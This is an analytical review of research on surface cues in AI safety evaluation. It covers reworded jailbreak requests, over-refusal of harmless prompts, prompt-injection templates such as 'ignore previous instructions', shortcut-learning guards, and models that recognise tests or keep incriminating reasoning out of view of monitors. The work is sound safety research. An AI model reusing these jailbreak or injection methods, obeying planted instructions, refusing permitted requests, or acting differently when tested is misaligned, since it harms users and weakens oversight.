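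For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues could find no harmless-sounding synonym. The word "bomb", for instance, has none. In such requests the same word is both the cue and the content, so removing it means describing the object indirectly or changing the scene. These items can't be used to test wording alone, so some confounding of the kind in Golchin and Wetter's study is hard to avoid.

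### Is it still the same request?

A rewritten item might ask for something different from the original, so Golchin and Wetter had GPT-4o describe each item's original aim, and the judge rated every answer against that description. If the rewriting had lost the aim, the judge was supposed to rate the answer as safer. This should catch answers that drift to another subject.

Whether the model should have refused remains an open question, since a game designer could send the same text in good faith. The model can't distinguish the designer from someone who means harm, so its response should depend on whether the content is too dangerous to give to either of them. A working recipe for a poison clearly is, but it is much less clear that a general account of how criminals organise themselves would be.

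In one successful attack shown in the study, Gemini 3 Pro's answer covers audience research, fake personas and forged documents. Golchin and Wetter match each part to tactics from real disinformation campaigns. They don't compare the answer with published accounts of those campaigns, so the practicality rating doesn't show how much the answer would add to an attacker's knowledge.

The study also includes no harmless requests in the same invented settings, so it could not have detected a model that refuses everyone who designs games.

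### The reliability of the judge

When GPT-5.1 both rewrites the items and judges the answers, the same error may affect both steps. If a rewritten request is no longer harmful, GPT-5.1 may miss the change and wrongly judge an answer to it as harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a general reason to worry about automated judges. It reports an audit on 100 HarmBench behaviours, with five attack methods and four open models. People labelled 6,642 responses that a version of the StrongREJECT grader had classified as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Four other judges were then tested on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average these judges did only slightly better than chance.

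These mistakes inflate the success rates of some attacks. Best-of-N, for example, tries a request up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to the characters, looking for a response that the judge flags. With that many attempts, the judge is likely to flag at least one response wrongly. To correct for this, the audit multiplies an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

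There are good reasons not to apply the 22% precision to Golchin and Wetter's 87.54%, which it would reduce to about 19%. The audit labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged, so it left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. GPT-5.1 was not among the judges. The rates in the table above also come from a single rewritten version of each item, which leaves far less room for the judge's errors to accumulate than thousands of attempts would.

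To check their judge, GPT-5.1, Golchin and Wetter also had three human experts rate 100 randomly chosen responses. The judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality, while pairs of experts agreed with each other 82% and 77% of the time on average. A majority verdict is less noisy than one person's opinion, so agreement with it should be higher, and these figures don't show that the judge is better than a human expert. Golchin and Wetter also acknowledge that one class dominated the ratings. If nearly all the responses were unsafe, a judge that always answered "unsafe" would also agree with the experts most of the time.

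Still, the human check limits how much of the result could be judging error. In the worst case, GPT-5.1 wrongly counted the answer towards a successful attack in every disagreement. Subtracting 10 points for safety and 6 for practicality would lower the AdvBench rate from about 88% to 72%. With the lower ends of the study's confidence intervals for agreement, 83% and 89%, the rate would be about 60%. Both figures are far above 4%, so the judge may have inflated the increase but can't have produced most of it, provided the 100 responses were typical. The check doesn't address the confounding of wording and setting, because it concerns only the answers.

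Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in showing that existing data sets are poor. Their numbers should be judged on the method, but independent replication would be especially useful.

### Harmful requests in literary and scholarly styles

The April 2026 benchmark by Galisai and colleagues is the closest thing to a replication. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to rewrite the harmful requests in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, in five styles: a cyberpunk tale, bureaucratic language, a fragmented text that needs interpretation, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. The resulting benchmark has 7,047 items, and they tested 31 models on it.

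The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, very close to the figure for AdvBench. The rewritten ones succeeded about 55% of the time (both 55.14% and 55.75% appear in the paper), with rates ranging from 36.83% for the memoir style to 64.68% for the theological style.

This study supports the claim that a low rate on openly worded requests doesn't carry over to other wordings. It used different source items, a different rewriter and mostly newer models, so the pattern doesn't depend on GPT-5.1 or on AdvBench. It is weaker evidence about triggering cues in particular, because the rewriting adds an attack as well as removing familiar words. Each rewritten item gives the model a demanding task, such as interpreting or translating the text, which Galisai and colleagues intend to compete with the model's safety training.

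The judging is also open to question. Three models vote on each response, but all three are among the 31 tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, is also the rewriter. The judges see the response without the request and are instructed to choose "unsafe" when uncertain. A majority vote gives limited protection against errors, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

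The differences between models are the most informative part. These are the success rates on rewritten items for some of the newer ones:

| Model | Attack success, rewritten items |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% |

Any bias in the judges probably affects all of these models to some extent, so it is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference. On items about chemical, biological and similar weapons, the two Claude models in the table complied with none, while DeepSeek-V3.2 complied with 90.7%. A model can evidently refuse a disguised request, at least in this format.

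It is uncertain whether the Claude models' low rates on the rewritten items come from resistance, because those items have fingerprints of their own. Each style uses a fixed template, and people rarely frame requests for weapons as medieval theology outside a benchmark. The same research group had already published on jailbreaks in verse in 2025, so developers could have trained their models to treat such styles as signs of an attack. A low rate on this benchmark, like one on AdvBench, could therefore reflect either resistance to attacks or detection of them.

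### Harmless requests that sound harmful

If models react to wording, they should also refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, and researchers documented this before the studies above. XSTest, published in 2024, contains hand-written prompts that are safe but sound alarming, along with unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts in 2025, including more than 1,000 that are especially likely to cause false refusals.

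The newest results come from Zhang and colleagues in November 2026. Besides the synonym swaps in harmless prompts described earlier, they ran a version that used the ranking of words to choose both the word to replace and its substitute. The effect was about the same size on OR-Bench, and it was significant on XSTest in seven of the eight models.

In another experiment, they added each of Qwen3.5-4B's ten most alarming words to 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 points compared with adding neutral words. In 98.6% of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. It therefore seems to take the word as evidence about the request and give it far too much weight, rather than refusing purely by reflex.

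*Refuse without Refusal* offers a hypothesis for this, based on treating the meaning of a request and its surface wording as two separate signals in a prompt. In safety training data, harmful prompts are often paired with answers that open with the same stock refusal. The model learns to associate that refusal with certain words that recur in those prompts. Those words alone can then trigger the refusal in a harmless prompt.

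Results from research on probes are mixed. According to *The Illusion of Intent*, probes that seemed to detect malicious intent fell from a score of 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A score that low means the probes ranked the prompts almost backwards, so removing the words probably did more than take information away. By contrast, Kwon trained a probe for harmfulness that gave AdvBench items an average score of 0.98 whether or not they contained trigger words.

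False refusals show that wording can cause a refusal, but not that a model would answer a harmful request if the wording were milder, because a model may react to both words and intent. Kwon's first model, for example, made many false refusals but still refused every harmful prompt that contained no trigger words. A model can also refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones that are mildly worded. Golchin and Wetter point out that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was known for refusing too much, yet it complied with about 80% of the rewritten AdvBench items. Making such a model more cautious about alarming words would increase its false refusals without protecting it against attackers who avoid those words.

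### Models tested so far

Golchin and Wetter tested Gemini 3 Pro and GLM 5.1, but their newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Galisai and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Neither study includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. The experiments that change single words cover only small open models. Because results varied so much between models in April 2026, neither the 88% nor the 55% is a good estimate for a newer model.

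Golchin and Wetter suspect that developers' private safety tests rely on the same cues. Their evidence is indirect. The rewriting worked on models from every developer, and the developers' own reports had also found those models reasonably safe. But private tests could differ a good deal from public ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, mentions "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of the model's safeguards. Harder items would help if the difficulty lies in recognising a harmful aim behind ordinary wording, but not if they are only more harmful requests in the same style.

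## Recognisable templates in prompt-injection tests, and defences that learn them

A planted instruction needs no alarming words. "Forward this message to the address below" is an ordinary sentence that becomes an attack only because a stranger put it into something the user asked the model to read. The cues that give away AdvBench items are therefore little help in recognising prompt-injection items. These are more often recognisable by a template: a stock opening phrase, a fixed position in the document, or a request unrelated to the user's task.

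### How planted instructions give themselves away

The best-known template is an instruction to the model to ignore its previous instructions. According to *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, handwritten phrases of this kind dominate the data developers use to train defences. Genuine emails and web pages hardly ever contain such phrases, so attack items that use them are easy to tell from harmless text. It is less certain that the phrases distinguish test attacks from real ones, since some real attackers probably copy them from public examples.

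The position of the planted instruction can be just as regular. BIPIA, a public test set that plants instructions in emails, tables and code, lets the tester put them at the start, in the middle or at the end. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) included 15,000 BIPIA items in a large collection of attacks and harmless text, and put every planted instruction at the end. A classifier trained on those items needs only the end of each one to find the instruction.

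The third giveaway is the attacker's request. OpenPromptInjection, another public set, uses seven standard language tasks as both user tasks and attacker tasks, so the two requests in a test item usually have nothing in common. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal, which has a similar effect.

The detector in *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) relies on this feature alone. It uses a language model to summarise the trusted prompt and the untrusted text as tasks of two to five words each, and raises an alarm if any task in the untrusted text is unrelated to the trusted one. With GPT-5-mini as the summariser, the detector missed 3.4% of AgentDojo's attacks and raised false alarms on 2.4% of its harmless inputs.

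Wang and colleagues regard the unrelated task as the one thing all prompt injections share. Attackers usually want something the user didn't ask for, so this feature is closer to the substance of an attack than a stock phrase is. But an attacker may want something within the user's task, such as a payment to the wrong account while the agent is paying bills. The rule would probably miss such an attack, and AgentDojo's random-looking pairings of user tasks and injected tasks contain few cases that would reveal the problem.

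### What a defence can learn from such data

Some defences retrain the model. StruQ divides each prompt into a field for instructions and a field for data, and trains the model to prioritise the instructions. SecAlign extends this by training the model to prefer a good answer over a bad one. Others are guards, which are separate classifiers that screen text before the model reads it.

The researchers behind *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* set out when such training goes wrong. Let *x* be a prompt, *z* its label (attack or harmless) and φ(*x*) a surface feature, such as a phrase or a position. A defence may come to rely on the feature when

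*I*(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ *I*(intent(*x*); *z*)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure in bits of how much one thing reveals about another.

In correctly labelled data, no feature can be more informative than intent, because intent determines the label. But a defence can still learn a feature instead of intent if the feature is almost as informative and easier to learn. Suppose half the training prompts are attacks, and a stock phrase appears in 98% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless prompts. The phrase carries 0.89 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1. A defence that rejects only the prompts that contain the phrase gets 98.5% of the training data right, so further training does little to make it learn about intent, which is harder.

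The researchers derive three biases from this. A defence has a *position bias* if it rejects harmless text more often just because it comes later in the prompt. It has a *token trigger bias* if a string common in attacks makes it reject harmless prompts. It has a *topic generalisation bias* if it performs much worse on harmless prompts about subjects missing from its training data.

They tested for all three using only harmless inputs, so every rejection is a mistake and nobody has to decide whether an attack was real. Of the four groups of inputs described earlier, this covers only the harmless ones, so it can't show whether a defence would miss an attack without the fingerprint.

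### The second question

For the position test, the researchers put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and scored the answers separately. These are the refusal rates on questions from MMLU:

| Model | Defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
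| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

With StruQ, Llama-3 answered 60% of first questions correctly and 5% of second ones. The pattern was similar on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the same model refused 14% of first questions and 66% of second ones.

The researchers counted a refusal whenever they could extract no answer, so a model that answered the first question and stopped was counted as refusing the second. An appendix indicates that the figures for the undefended models come from prompts with a single question. If so, the rise from 4% to 90% was measured across different inputs. The contrast between 6% and 90% doesn't have this problem, because both figures come from the same model and prompts.

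A model trained with StruQ was wrong to skip the second question in the Llama-3 prompts, because the system prompt asked for answers to both questions. The first question was in the user's block and the second was in a separate block marked "input", apparently the data field. The model is supposed to ignore instructions in that field, but here a trusted instruction had told it to work on the question, much as a user might ask it to summarise a document. The mistake suggests an overly crude rule about the data field more than a tendency to ignore whatever comes late.

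The results for Mistral are better evidence of a position bias. Its prompts put both questions in a single instruction block, with no data field to ignore, and the defended versions still refused 62% and 90% of the second questions.

Instead of learning to treat late text as suspect, the model may simply have learned to give one answer and stop, if its training prompts mostly contained one task each. Training the same model on the same prompts without the attacks would test this, but the study compares the defended models only with the originals. In a further test that gave Mistral five questions at a time, its response rate with StruQ fell sharply from the second question onwards, which fits either explanation.

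### Trigger words and unfamiliar topics

The trigger test used 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words associated with attacks. LakeraGuard, a commercial guard, flagged 58.5% of these prompts, but only 9.1% of a separate set of ordinary harmless prompts. The researchers attribute gaps of this size to a single trigger word.

That overstates the effect, because the two sets differ in more than the trigger words. The researchers also deleted the words from the same 113 prompts, which is a much fairer comparison:

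| Guard | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words had a large effect on ProtectAI v2. They account for about 11 of the 49 points for LakeraGuard, and Deepset flagged nearly everything either way. Among the retrained models, Llama-3 with SecAlign wrongly classified 15.9% of the trigger prompts as injections, against 7.1% for the undefended model, while Mistral with SecAlign misclassified none. Token trigger bias is real, but its size varies widely between defences.

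The evidence for a topic bias is much weaker. The researchers reported that average accuracy on three exam sets fell after defence training, for example from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign, but they didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. These averages are supposed to be for single questions, yet five of the six match those from the two-question prompts to within a tenth of a point, so most of the drop may be the position effect counted a second time. When a question came first, Llama-3 with StruQ was only 2 points less accurate than the original model on GPQA and 8 points less on MMLU.

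### Leaving out a whole dataset

A classifier can also learn to recognise which dataset an item came from. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets, which together held about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples include planted instructions, jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and attempts to extract a password.

Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. The 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron are all harmless, while nearly 10,000 emails from a Microsoft prompt-injection contest are all attacks. A classifier that can tell the two collections apart can label these emails correctly without detecting injected instructions.

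Fomin trained simple probes on the internal activations of four language models. In the usual test, the probe trains on part of each dataset and is tested on the rest. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, it trains on all the datasets but one and is tested on the one left out, with each dataset left out in turn. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random attack above a random harmless input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

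| Model | Usual test | One dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, this means the probe ranks about 9 pairs in 100 wrongly instead of 4 in 1,000. Results also vary widely around the average. When InjecAgent, a set of planted instructions in tool outputs, was left out, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

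Fomin trained another classifier to identify an item's source dataset from Llama's activations. It was right 89.1% of the time, and 96.6% when a second network had first converted the activations into more interpretable features. Guessing among the 17 or 18 datasets would be right far less often.

This shows that the shortcut is available, but it doesn't show that the probes use it. Fomin therefore looked at how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. A feature's retention is the smallest value of *w*₋ᵢ/*w* over all the datasets, where *w* is its weight in the full classifier and *w*₋ᵢ is its weight with dataset *i* left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, which Fomin counts as a shortcut. With other thresholds, the share ranges from 14% to 56%.

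Removing those 14 features changed the score by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carry the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, also failed to close it. One removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, and accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps in recognising attacks.

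Accuracy may also drop because the left-out dataset contains a kind of attack that no other dataset contains, and not because a fingerprint was lost. When Fomin left out all three collections of planted instructions at once, accuracy on them was 61.6%, barely lower than the 62.3% when he left out one at a time. On average, then, training on two of these collections taught the probe almost nothing that helped with the third, although all three contain the same general kind of attack. The difference was large for plain harmful requests, where accuracy was 44.6% with both AdvBench and HarmBench left out and 71.1% with one left out. Those two sets closely resemble each other, so success on one after training on the other is a weak test of generalisation.

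### Guards on public and new prompts

Released guards show a similar drop. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. Most of the prompts were harmful requests or jailbreaks, not planted instructions. Young's summary diagram gives detection rates of 54–91% on public prompts and 3–50% on new ones, but the results for individual guards, which cover nine of the ten, range from 51–91% on public prompts and 24–51% on new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best on public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

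These figures need a lot of caution. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that blocked nothing would score nearly 40% on the public set and 7% on the new one. This difference can't explain the result for Qwen3Guard, which blocked 82% of harmful prompts overall. But some of the new "attacks" look harmless. One comes from a customer who wants a late refund because of a death in the family, and a guard built to stop dangerous content may be right to let it through. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles expected to get past guards.

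Young points out that the guards may have seen the public prompts during training. If so, they recognise individual items rather than a shared style. Under either explanation, the public score is a poor guide to performance on new attacks. Rewording the items would help against memorisation but might leave a shared template in place.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence specific to prompt injection. They tested DataSentinel, a model trained to repeat a secret key when the text it reads is clean, so that a missing key signals an injection. It missed none of the attacks in its own test set, 49% of those in AgentDojo and 67% of those in a new set that Wang and colleagues built. The 67% figure is doubtful because, in their results for the new set's three difficulty levels, DataSentinel missed at most 55% at any level, and the overall rate can't be higher than that. The AgentDojo result alone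 shows that a perfect score on a defence's own test may not carry over to another.

### Harmless instructions as a control

Instructions in tool outputs are often harmless. A grammar checker might advise a writing assistant to use the active voice, which is the kind of help the user wanted. A defence that treats every embedded instruction as an attack would block this advice, but most injection tests can't reveal the mistake. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlignSentinel* that OpenPromptInjection, InjecAgent and AgentDojo contain only hostile instructions and text without instructions, so the presence of any instruction is a fingerprint that perfectly separates the attacks from the harmless text.

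One test uses three kinds of input. Misaligned inputs contain an instruction meant to override the task set by a more trusted source, aligned inputs contain one that supports that task, and the rest contain no relevant instruction. The aligned inputs are the control, because they share the form of an attack but not its purpose. For text planted in tool outputs, each of 80 simulated agents has about 200 misaligned inputs, 100 aligned inputs and 100 with no relevant instruction.

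The control exposed different failures in different detectors. DataSentinel wrongly flagged 48% of harmless tool outputs in the entertainment domain and 46% in the language domain, but almost none in shopping. PromptGuard 2 raised no false alarms but missed 70% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the domain. Jia and colleagues' own detector, which measures how strongly the model's attention links the tool output to the user's request, made almost no errors.

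Scores that good may partly reflect a new fingerprint. GPT-4o wrote the harmless and the hostile tool outputs in separate steps with different prompts, so they may differ in style as well as purpose. One of the comparison detectors, a text classifier that sees only the tool output and not the user's request, made no errors in four of the eight domains. Whether an instruction is aligned depends on the request, so this classifier should struggle unless the hostile instructions are recognisable on their own. Some are openly malicious, which would explain part of its success. Classifiers in language inference similarly did well after reading only one of the two sentences.

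The detector did transfer to other tests, again making almost no errors on the tool-use part of IHEval, which other researchers built. The control is still a clear improvement on earlier tests, but ideally the aligned and misaligned instructions would come from the same process and differ only in whether they serve the user's task.

### Injections that are part of the work

Defences that did well against fixed strings have repeatedly done poorly against attackers who adapt their text to the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues (2025), cited by Fomin, found this for twelve recent defences. Newer fixed tests can't replace adaptive attackers, but some remove the more obvious templates.

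*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 40 long computing tasks, such as fixing errors and deploying software. The agent works in an isolated but real computer environment and can run any command. The planted instructions are in places it is likely to read to finish the task, including source files, settings and the output of its own commands. Their position also varies, so an agent can't just distrust the last lines of a document. The 56 attack scenarios range from leaking credentials to corrupting files.

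Across 19 models, an automated judge counted 19.6% of the attacks as successful, while checks for concrete traces, such as altered files, found 15.4%. Compared with human labels, the judge tended to miss successful attacks, so 19.6% may be too low. Explicit refusals were rare, at 1% or less for every model. GPT-5 carried out 26.3% of the attacks and still finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the model often treated planted instructions as steps the task required.

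Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short and the checks for concrete traces gave it a rate of 11.4%, so the low figure is not a sign of resistance.

INFUSE doesn't show how much the more natural placement matters. Measuring that would require running the same attacks in the same tasks twice, once with a stock phrase at the end of a file and once blended into the text. Some fingerprints also remain, because the 56 scenarios recur across tasks and a demand for a private key is seldom related to fixing a program.

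The software around the model also affects the rates. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models, and only 22.4% succeeded again. Part of that fall may be chance, because they selected cases that had succeeded in a single run, and some of those would probably fail on a second try even in the original software.

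They also tested several defences on a subset of tasks and attacks where agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, 58.2% of these attacks succeeded. Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, which were designed for chat, lowered the rate only to about 44%, while a written warning to the agent about planted instructions lowered it to 14.3%. Computing tasks often involve legitimate embedded instructions, such as installation steps in a project's documentation, so an agent that ignored every embedded instruction would fail many tasks. With the warning, task completion fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B but rose by 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini.

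## Recognising a test as opposed to recognising an attack

An agent that refuses a planted instruction may have recognised an attack, or it may have recognised that the scenario was a test. The refusal looks the same in both cases, but only recognising attacks can protect users after release.

Researchers can check whether a model recognises a test by asking it, reading its written reasoning, or training a probe on its activations. These methods often give different results, even for the same kind of input.

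### Asking the model

Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first broad measurement of how well models recognise tests, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split equally among chat tests, real chats, agent tests and real agent sessions. Nine models were given five differently worded prompts and judged whether each transcript came from a test. Two people also made these judgements for comparison.

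Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall at recognising tests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On agent transcripts it scored 0.95, and people scored 0.996. Chats were harder, with the best models scoring between 0.71 and 0.77 and people scoring 0.81. Agent tests may be easier to spot because a simulated workplace contains many more details that can look wrong than a single question does.

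Needham and colleagues also measured objective awareness by asking models what each test was for. When the prompt stated that the transcript was a test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the purpose 93% of the time and GPT-4o 89%. Without that statement, Claude was still right 84% of the time, and nearly half the time when the questions were also open-ended.

All nine models labelled too many transcripts as tests. The headline score doesn't show this, because it measures only how well a model ranks tests above real conversations. A model that gave every test a 95% probability of being a test, and every real conversation 90%, would score a perfect 1 despite judging nearly everything to be a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore lab Neo Research gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% on evaluation awareness, but this is hard to interpret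 without the corresponding rate for real conversations.

Later models do somewhat better. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them on 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. These figures aren't comparable with Needham's, because the transcripts and questions were different. For each model, Li and colleagues searched a list of 20 questions for the set of up to five that worked best, which raised some scores by as much as 0.08.

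Their results include StrongREJECT, the set of forbidden questions described earlier, and Petri, a tool in which one model plays out scenarios to audit another. These are the shares of "test" answers, averaged over each model's questions:

| Model | StrongREJECT | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 97% |

When asked, these models mostly classify harmful-request items as tests, but the wording of the question matters a lot. GPT-5.4 called 85% of the StrongREJECT transcripts tests when asked where they came from, but only 15% when asked about the likely motive. Perhaps it took the second question to be about what the request was meant to obtain.

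The models also often classify real conversations as tests. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, six models gave real coding sessions an average score of about 0.5, where 1 means every answer was "test". The best comparison for StrongREJECT would be harmful requests from real users, which are hard to label. Li and colleagues count 20 prompts from an Anthropic red-team collection as deployment, although the people who wrote them were trying to find a model's weaknesses.

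Asking a model whether an input is a test raises that possibility, so the model may say "test" about an input it would otherwise have answered without considering the matter. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound. The bound also assumes that the model answers honestly, but a model could hide its awareness by giving false answers.

### What gives a scenario away

The models' explanations in Needham's study included references to particular formatting, synthetic web pages and "flag" structures, presumably the hidden strings that solvers have to find in security exercises. Gemini 2.5 Pro and other strong models sometimes named the benchmark. The researchers' question was also a cue, since some models reasoned that only a test would include it.

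Some test writers announce the test outright. One item in GDPval, a set of professional tasks, is a request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet that includes a note that someone will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 judged the task practical, reasoning that real work gets reviewed too. The same feature can reveal a test to one model and not to another.

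Out-of-place material is another cue that a model is being tested. During a retrieval test, Claude 3 Opus speculated that the sentence it had to find had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". A planted instruction unrelated to the user's task stands out similarly, so a model might use the same fingerprint to recognise both an attack and a test.

Honeypots, scenarios built to give a model a chance to misbehave, have contrived stakes and usually one conspicuous temptation. Donnelly and colleagues found that the ordinary version of Qwen3.5-27B mentioned an intent to evaluate it in 13.5% of Agentic Misalignment scenarios, which give an agent a reason to turn against its employer, compared with 0.5% in AgentHarm, which simply asks agents to do harmful things. Anthropic found a related pattern in Claude Mythos 5.1. In some transcripts, a readout of the model's activations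 indicated that it thought the environment was fake and offered a chance to take an unauthorised action.

Placeholder names, almost empty file systems and tool replies that contradict one another probably also give a test away, because a convincing workplace takes a lot of work to simulate. The evidence for these is much weaker. Li and colleagues, for example, measure how recognisable whole benchmarks are, but don't vary such details one at a time.

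Some of the evidence that a conversation is a test may come from the model's reply rather than the test item. Li and colleagues cut real coding conversations down to the user's first message and one reply. With GPT-5.4's original replies, the average "test" score was 0.72. When the judging models wrote their own replies to the same messages, the average was 0.41. For conversations with Claude Opus 4.5, the two figures were 0.57 and 0.49. A high "test" score for a benchmark can therefore partly reflect how the model under test answers, and rewriting the items would not change that.

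### Reading the reasoning

Developers usually report the rate of verbalised awareness, which they measure by having a second model search the tested model's reasoning and answers for mentions of a test. This avoids suggesting to the tested model that it is being tested, but it misses every case where the model recognises the test without saying so.

Such cases can be common enough to reverse a trend. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute of two successive Claude models:

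| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would conclude that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths. The later question may have prompted some of the recognition, so 45.5% may overstate what Opus 4.6 recognised during the task. But Opus 4.5 was asked the same question, which makes the increase harder to dismiss.

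Reported rates since then show no consistent trend. In June 2026, Anthropic described verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in earlier models. That month, it also called evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 significant and "not always verbalized". In September, the verbalised rate for Mythos 5.1 was in line with previous models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a wider category, "verbalized metagaming", for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to stress that this measure covers only what appears in the reasoning. The card reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. As models get better at controlling their reasoning text, a low rate of verbalised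 awareness becomes weaker evidence that they don't recognise tests.

Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it recognises a test also produces false alarms. The ordinary Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning mentioned an intent to evaluate the model on 7.5% of StrongREJECT items and 9.5% of real WildChat conversations. By this measure, the harmful requests looked no more like tests than ordinary use did, although some WildChat users were probably testing the chatbot.

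Verbalised awareness still has practical consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

### The dispute over probes

A probe might detect recognition that the model never expresses. To build the usual kind, researchers run the model on prompts that suggest a test and on prompts that suggest real use, average the activations *a* for each group, and take the difference:

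*v* = mean *a*(test prompts) − mean *a*(deployment prompts)

A new prompt gets a high score if its activations point in the direction *v*. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained a probe on each of six training sets at each of the model's 80 layers, 480 in total, and kept the best probe for each training set.

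The arithmetic will find a direction for any difference between the two groups, whether or not it has to do with testing. Viliana Devbunova tested how much this matters in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (March 2026), with Llama 3.1 8B. She trained a standard probe, here a simple classifier, to separate exam questions in benchmark format from requests that real users had typed. Then she had another model rewrite user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and added a conversational test set. These are the shares that each probe labelled as tests:

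| Input | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests as typed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's predictions depended almost entirely on format. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the tone. The second probe was trained on tests and user requests in both formats, a form of matched training in which format no longer predicts the label. Its error on the reformatted requests fell to 7.2%.

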